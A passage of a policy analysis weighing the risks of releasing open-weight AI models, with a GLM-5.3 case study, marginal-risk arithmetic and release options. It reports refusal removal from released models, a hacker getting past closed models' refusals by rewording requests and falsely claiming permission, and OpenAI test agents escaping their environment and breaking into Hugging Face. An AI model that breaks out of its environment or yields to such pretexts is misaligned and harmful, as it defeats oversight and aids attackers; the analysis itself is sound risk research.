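Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight models released between January and October 2025. Only OpenAI reported testing a deliberately modified version. The other nine families included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma 3. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some of their developers may have run such tests without publishing them, but outsiders still had no worst-case results from those developers to check. Six of the ten described at least some attempt to make the training data safer, so the gap was more in testing modified versions than in safety work generally.

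Nobody appears to have repeated this count for 2026, though there are signs of improvement. The American company Thinking Machines published a release policy, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, that commits it to safety testing and staged releases. Z.AI let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 before opening wider access and then publishing the weights.

Tse and colleagues' framework, which Z.AI helped write, uses the trained-for-harm assumption, but it came out in November 2026, almost three months after GLM-5.3's weights. Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 without refusals also came out after the release. Such tests are much more useful before a release, when the developer can still change its plans.

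### Marginal risk

A model can be dangerous and still add little to the danger that already exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the additional risk compared with closed models, web searches and other existing technology. An assessor following their method would:

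1. name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources;
2. describe the risk that exists without open-weight models;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk;
5. consider how easily society could defend against the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. In their preliminary analysis, open-weight models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. The added risk was considerable for fake sexual images of real people, partly because once somebody shared an image model adapted for the purpose, non-experts found it much easier to use than Photoshop. The marginal risk therefore included the loss of an expertise barrier. The analysis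 of software flaws needs redoing because it dates from February 2024, long before open-weight models could build working browser exploits.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took the same approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report required by a presidential order. It concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). But in a passage quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency called quantifying marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" and favoured gathering better evidence first. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level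 consensus that marginal risk was the right standard for judging openness.

The expertise barrier complicates the choice of baseline, because people with different skills have different alternatives. An expert can modify any open-weight model, so a new release helps the expert only if it is better than the best existing one. A novice who can only install an application is limited to models that someone else has already modified. A capable older model that nobody has modified therefore belongs only in the expert's baseline. An assessment should give a separate marginal risk figure for each group.

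### The rising baseline

Marginal risk has a serious weakness when developers keep releasing models. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases can produce a large one that no assessment reports. If every new model raises novices' chance of success by 10 percent relative to the previous one, then after ten releases the chance is 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times what it was, even though each developer could truthfully have called its contribution small.

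The baseline rose while OpenAI was assessing gpt-oss. OpenAI first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through the assessment. It cited their performance as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. The two competitors' releases thus made gpt-oss look safer, although the model itself had not changed.

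Defenders of marginal risk assessment can reply that this is how it should work. If people can already download a model that is nearly as capable, withholding the new one prevents very little harm and sacrifices its benefits. The developer cannot undo earlier releases, so its decision should depend on what it can still affect. On this view, the 2.6-fold increase is a real problem, but no single developer can solve it by holding back the tenth model.

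The reply is convincing for a developer whose model is less capable than those already available. It is weaker if the developer's own earlier models make up much of the baseline, since the company could then justify each release by pointing to its previous one. It also depends on competitors behaving the same way whatever the developer does, but one company's release may encourage another's.

An assessment would do better to report two comparisons, one with the models available now and one with those available on a fixed past date. The first shows what this release would change, and the second shows the cumulative change since that date. Wallace and colleagues warn that open-weight releases could gradually reach High without any clear jump, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues suggest periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend calls for a different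 release threshold. Defences may have improved since the fixed date, so the assessor should update the estimate of defences even while holding the models constant.

### Why access and uplift multiply

An invented example shows what happens when a barrier falls and a model also becomes more helpful. Suppose that people can attempt a certain crime only with a model that does not refuse, and that 1 in 100,000 people is willing to try. For each group, the expected number of successes is

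people × willing share × share with access × success rate.

| Group | People | Willing | Success rate | Expected successes with full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Technically literate people | 1 million | 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Everyone else | 100 million | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

If only experts have access, the total is 0.01. Giving everyone access lets 10,000 times as many willing people try, but the total only triples, to 0.03, because the newcomers almost always fail.

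Now suppose a better model raises the last group's success rate a hundredfold, to 0.001, and does nothing for the other two. If only experts have access, the total stays at 0.01, since the people the model would help can't use it. If everyone has access, the last group contributes 1 expected success and the total becomes 1.02. Easy access alone triples the risk and the better model alone leaves it unchanged, but together they multiply it by 102.

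An assessor who studies either factor alone can therefore be badly wrong. Testing the better model on experts would show no uplift, and an assessor who tested only the released version and assumed that refusals would stop the last group would get 0.02 instead of 1.02.

A partial barrier still helps while it lasts. If it keeps out 90 percent of the last group, the expected number of successes falls from 1.02 to 0.12. But if these are annual totals and attempts are spread evenly over the year, a barrier that disappears after two weeks prevents little. Even one that kept out the whole group for those two weeks would prevent only about 0.04 of the 1.02 successes expected in the first year. An assessor should therefore enter the barrier as a delay, not as a permanent 90 percent discount.

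The hundredfold increase is far larger than anything the biology trial with novices suggested for models from mid-2025. The example also counts every success as equally harmful, although an expert's would probably do more damage, and it assumes that experts are as willing as anyone else. It is useful because it shows that, once access is easy, the total depends most on the success rate of the largest and least skilled group. That rate is also the hardest to measure, because a study would need an enormous number of participants to tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 1,000.

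### What an assessment should state

Readers can't tell how long an uplift estimate will hold unless they know what the assessor assumed. Four items would cover most of these assumptions. The gpt-oss study gives clear examples of the first two, and its publication date and comparison models provide the third. The triggers in the last row are suggestions.

| Item | Example for gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Attacker skill, given separately for the person who modifies the model and the person who uses it | Modifier: a technical team with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. User: a novice, in the case of biology |
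| Tools assumed | A web browser for biology, a browser and a command line for hacking, and basic agent software |
| Date of validity | August 2025, compared with the open-weight models then available |
| Trigger for retesting | Agent software that clearly raises hacking scores, or a trial in which novices succeed much more often |

An uplift assessment should state its assumptions about who can modify the model separately from its assumptions about what users can do with a modified copy. The first kind fails as soon as one person shares a modified copy, while the second fails more gradually, as tools take over more of the work.

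Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after any material change to a model's training data, later training, design, tools or form of release. Those triggers suit a developer preparing its next version. After a release, the weights stay the same and the important changes happen outside the model, so the list should also include events such as better agent software or the publication of specialist data that was previously hard to assemble.

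The comparison with other models should expire first, and a few months seems reasonable, since OpenAI's comparison changed before the company had finished its assessment. The estimate of what the model can do might last up to a year, or less in hacking, where new agent software can quickly improve an old model's results. Released weights can't be recalled, but retesting can warn defenders that a model they had judged harmless has become useful to attackers.

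## What does the timeline imply for releasing model weights?

A developer that releases a popular open-weight model should expect unskilled people to have access to a copy without refusals within two weeks. Defenders who start preparing on the release date therefore have very little time. They have more if they start when a closed model first shows the same ability. For hacking, this gives them about four to seven extra months, far longer than the expertise barrier lasts.

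### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute measured closed models' head start over open-weight models. It gave models 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually take ten years' experience, and allowed five attempts at each. It then matched open-weight models with closed models that had similar results and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as closed models from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

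The institute also tested a longer, 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. In its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the institute had found a gap of six to ten months.

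The gap between open-weight and closed models has probably narrowed, but the evidence is limited. The 2026 figures come from only two open-weight models, and the old and new ranges overlap. Closed models are released at intervals, so matching an open-weight model to the nearest closed one can make the estimated gap wrong by a month or two. The institute made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so their real lag may be slightly shorter. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

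Other measurements mostly fall in the same range. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's hacking ability similar to that of a closed model from February. Its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, estimates that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. Estimates of the lag in GLM-5.3's hacking ability range from CAISI's four months to Barry's six or seven.

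The UK institute warned that it could not predict from its July result whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 came close to it on one exploit-building test, so the jumps don't seem to have lengthened the lag much.

The institute calls the gap "preparation time". Suppose a closed model gains a new hacking ability on 1 January, comparable open weights appear between 1 May and 1 August, and someone publishes a modified copy a week later. Unskilled people would then get a model with that ability and no refusals 18 to 31 weeks after 1 January, and the expertise barrier would account for one of those weeks.

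Defenders benefit directly from this time only if they can use the closed model. Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders with access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Organisations outside the programme could benefit from the resulting patches but couldn't use the model to check their own systems.

### What Z.ai did with two weeks

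Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to its model card, all its improvement over GLM-5.2 came from further training. Z.ai first gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. It also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for flaws, according to Axios. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, cited in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), said no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public justification for delaying weights.

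Z.ai's post about the weights is dated 28 August, but *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*, from the Italian company noze, says the files went up on 25 August. The delay was therefore 11 to 14 days.

That is long enough for some outside testing. In July, CAISI and the UK institute tested Kimi K3 during the 11 days between its launch and the planned release of its weights. A fuller assessment seems to take longer. CAISI published its reports on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 about three weeks after each model's weights came out, too late to affect the release.

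A two-week delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights is not long enough to fix much software. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 flaws, more than 1,000 of them serious. According to The AI Wire's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3* (2026), a brief news item, Z.ai had disclosed only 53 when it announced GLM-5.3 and was keeping the other 2,383 confidential, presumably so that the software's owners could fix them first. Two weeks later, anyone could download the model and search the same programs. Z.ai's older models may have found many of the flaws, in which case attackers could already have been finding them too.

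Even when a patch exists, users take time to install it. Kenna Security found that half of flaws were fixed within about 22 days in Google and Microsoft products, but within about 900 days in Linux and SAP software. At those rates, 64 percent of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products and 99 percent of those in Linux and SAP software would remain unfixed after 14 days. Some of the flaws that Z.ai reported were in the core of Linux.

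Z.ai also used the time to strengthen the model's safeguards, though Anthropic bypassed them in at least 64 percent of attempts in later tests. A delay may be most useful because it lets the developer change its mind. Z.ai gave up some of that advantage by announcing a release date. It could instead have tied the release to a condition, such as outside testers finishing their work or software owners fixing the most serious flaws.

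Z.ai's one remaining control is a licence condition that requires companies with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass its security review before selling access to GLM-5.3. The condition applies to only a handful of cloud companies, and criminals would ignore a licence anyway. By 2 September, people had downloaded GLM-5.3 about 94,000 times and a smaller version, which has no such condition, about 441,000 times.

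### The case for releasing weights

Most of the benefits of open weights go to people with no interest in removing refusals. The UK AI Security Institute notes that open weights allow private use and research, and give users a model that no provider can change or withdraw. Open-weight models are also cheaper. At advertised prices, one run of the institute's network test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

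Defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse to help investigate an attack. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face wanted to investigate with leading US models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more.

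Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Weidmann, Heretic's developer, makes a stronger version of this argument. He told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and that letting only the powerful have unrestricted models "will lock in power structure forever". His argument supports removing refusals as well as releasing weights, while someone who accepts Seger's could still want developers to make refusals as durable as possible.

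Finally, a developer that withholds its weights doesn't stop others from releasing theirs. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing computer systems. This argument is persuasive for a developer whose model is no better than those already available, but much less so for the developer of the best open-weight model, because a single release can add a lot of capability. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on building exploits.

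### The case for holding them back

A developer can release a model's weights later if it waits, but it can't take them back once they are out. This is a reason to wait when nobody is sure how dangerous the model is, especially if customers can use it through an interface in the meantime. The expertise barrier once weakened this argument, because a developer could hope to learn about a problem before most misusers had a copy modified to comply with harmful requests, but a barrier of a few days leaves almost no time for that.

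Three days after GLM-5.3 was announced, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by warning that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Henry Papadatos of the group SaferAI told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He thinks Delangue overstates the benefit to defenders, because hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, can't change their methods in a week.

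Some of the possible harm requires no technical skill. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, told NPR that he was struck by how cheerfully some modified models encourage a user who proposes building a bomb. He worries about how this could affect an isolated person. Such a person might never finish a bomb but could still attack someone by simpler means.

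Many of these positions match the commercial interests of the companies that hold them. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and Hugging Face hosts open ones. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the US to develop more of them. This is a reason to check the companies' factual claims, several of which are testable.

### Which facts would settle it?

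Delangue and Papadatos disagree about whether defenders can fix the vulnerabilities a model finds before attackers exploit them. Each may be right about different software. Defenders have a good chance with a browser that updates itself, but a hospital running old software may stay vulnerable for years, however good its AI tools are.

They also disagree about how dangerous current models are, and the evidence on this goes out of date quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. It cites the joint UK and US test in July, in which Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice on any of 41 exploit-building tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. But GLM-5.3, released the following month, built complete exploits in Anthropic's tests.

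Keeping a model closed does not always stop criminals from using it. Uren describes a hacker, apparently a young man in Addis Ababa, who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security group OALABS Research obtained his working files. His security was so poor that he edited his CV on a hacked server he was using to launch attacks. He typed vague requests, and the models worked out the technical steps. In more than 1,000 sessions, they flagged only ten policy violations, and he got around those by rewording his requests and insisting that he had permission.

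If closed models can help a careless novice as much as one did in this case, releasing weights adds less danger than critics suppose. But the case also suggests that some unskilled people can already do real damage with a model that doesn't refuse their requests, which makes releasing the weights of a better model riskier. Uren says the hacker could easily have done the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, but nobody appears to have tested this.

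Safeguards on closed models may have improved since. Fasano and colleagues report that the methods that defeated GLM-5.3's refusals failed against Claude models with safeguards. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the test may not have covered someone who patiently pretends to be a security tester. A trial by an outside group, with the same novices using both open and closed models, would be better evidence.

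Better measurements would not settle the argument about who should control AI. Someone who thinks control by a few companies is the greater danger might favour release even if it clearly increased cybercrime.

### Comparing the options

How much a developer gains by choosing one form of release over another depends on how long the expertise barrier lasts. For software that users update quickly, the table gives a rough estimate of the share of machines still vulnerable when unskilled people get a version of the model without refusals. It assumes that patches become available as soon as defenders can use the model, that users then install half of the remaining patches every 22 days, and that a rival releases equally capable weights after four months.

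| Option | Barrier lasts a year | Barrier lasts a month | Barrier lasts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Under 1% | 39% | 97% |
| Staged release, with defenders getting access two weeks early | Under 1% | 25% | 62% |
| Access through an interface only | Under 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Withheld from everyone, including defenders | Under 1%, four months later | 39%, four months later | 97%, four months later |

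With a one-day barrier, a two-week stage cuts the vulnerable share from 97 to 62 percent, and a two-month stage would cut it to about 15 percent. Either stage would make little difference for this kind of software if the barrier lasted a year, because users would have installed nearly all the patches before unskilled attackers arrived.

Withholding a model from everyone gives defenders four more months, but they can't use that time to find flaws unless they have another model that is just as good. Offering access through an interface does much better in this calculation because defenders can start work immediately. But the calculation assumes that the interface keeps criminals out, and the Addis Ababa case gives reason to doubt that. OpenAI and Anthropic now require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, which should help but also excludes small defenders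 who don't qualify.

The table is optimistic in other ways. Software owners need time to write patches, as with Z.ai's 2,383 undisclosed flaws. Experts can misuse released weights from the first day, even if the expertise barrier delays everyone else. When it takes 900 days to patch half the machines running a piece of software, about 91 percent of them would still be vulnerable even under interface access with a one-day barrier. No release policy helps those users much, so Uren is right that they need faster patching.

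Filtering the training data is a poor defence against hacking, but it can be combined with any of these options to protect against biological misuse. The filter's value then depends on how soon someone restores the missing knowledge and publishes the result. If that takes a year, governments and laboratories have a year to improve their own controls. A month would mainly leave time for more testing, and a day would make the filter almost useless against deliberate misuse.

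If a model is clearly better at hacking than existing open-weight models, the best choice seems to be to offer access through an interface first, then release the weights in stages over at least two months. The final date would depend on how many serious flaws software owners have fixed. By waiting, the developer may lose customers to a competitor that releases first. Full release is easier to defend for a model that adds nothing to what people can already download, because a delay protects almost nobody.

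### What platforms can do after release

Hosting platforms can make modified copies of a model harder to find, though they can't restore its refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as cited by NPR, says that sites such as Hugging Face can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. Hugging Face removed the modified copy of GLM-5.3 whose maker advertised it for cyberattacks, but a rule based on purpose leaves a large gap because the next maker could upload the same weights without the advertisement.

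A rule against any model with its refusals removed would be easier to enforce, since many makers label their models that way. But makers would probably then drop the labels, so the platform would have to test models itself. The rule would also affect researchers and police who use such models to study attacks.

Repackaging is concentrated in a few accounts, so platforms could start with those. Within about a week of GLM-5.3's release, one publisher's compressed copies had about 75,000 downloads, roughly four fifths as many as Z.ai's original. Those copies had their refusals intact, but they show how widely one repackager's copies can spread. If the few largest repackagers agreed not to compress modified models, casual users would have fewer versions that run on their computers.

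However, other accounts could take over the work. Uren's description of Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against malware networks, gives an idea of how long takedowns last. Police disrupted a program called Bumblebee in May 2024, and it was back by October. Two others returned, one within three months and the other within six. The disruption still forced criminals to rebuild their systems and made them warier of one another.

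Modified models would probably return faster after a takedown than malware networks do, since restoring a model takes only an upload, while a malware network needs servers and infected machines. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his tool available if platforms start removing modified models. Takedowns are therefore most useful in the first days after a release, before many people have copies, and against users who would give up if they found nothing on the main site.

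### What the law requires

A voluntary White House framework provides for reviewing some closed frontier models for hacking risk, but The Next Web reports that it apparently doesn't yet cover open-weight models, whose developers can't fix a problem after release. The government may change this. In April 2026, members of the House of Representatives attended a demonstration of modified models, and in August Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models.

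The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts developers of freely licensed open-weight models from some documentation duties. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them, including by simulating attacks, and reduce the risks they find. The Act doesn't prohibit them from publishing the weights afterwards.

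China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, regulate services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop models without offering such a service, and they set no separate test for publishing weights.

A rule in one country would have limited effect. The US could require its own companies to delay releasing model weights, but Americans could still download a comparable Chinese model.
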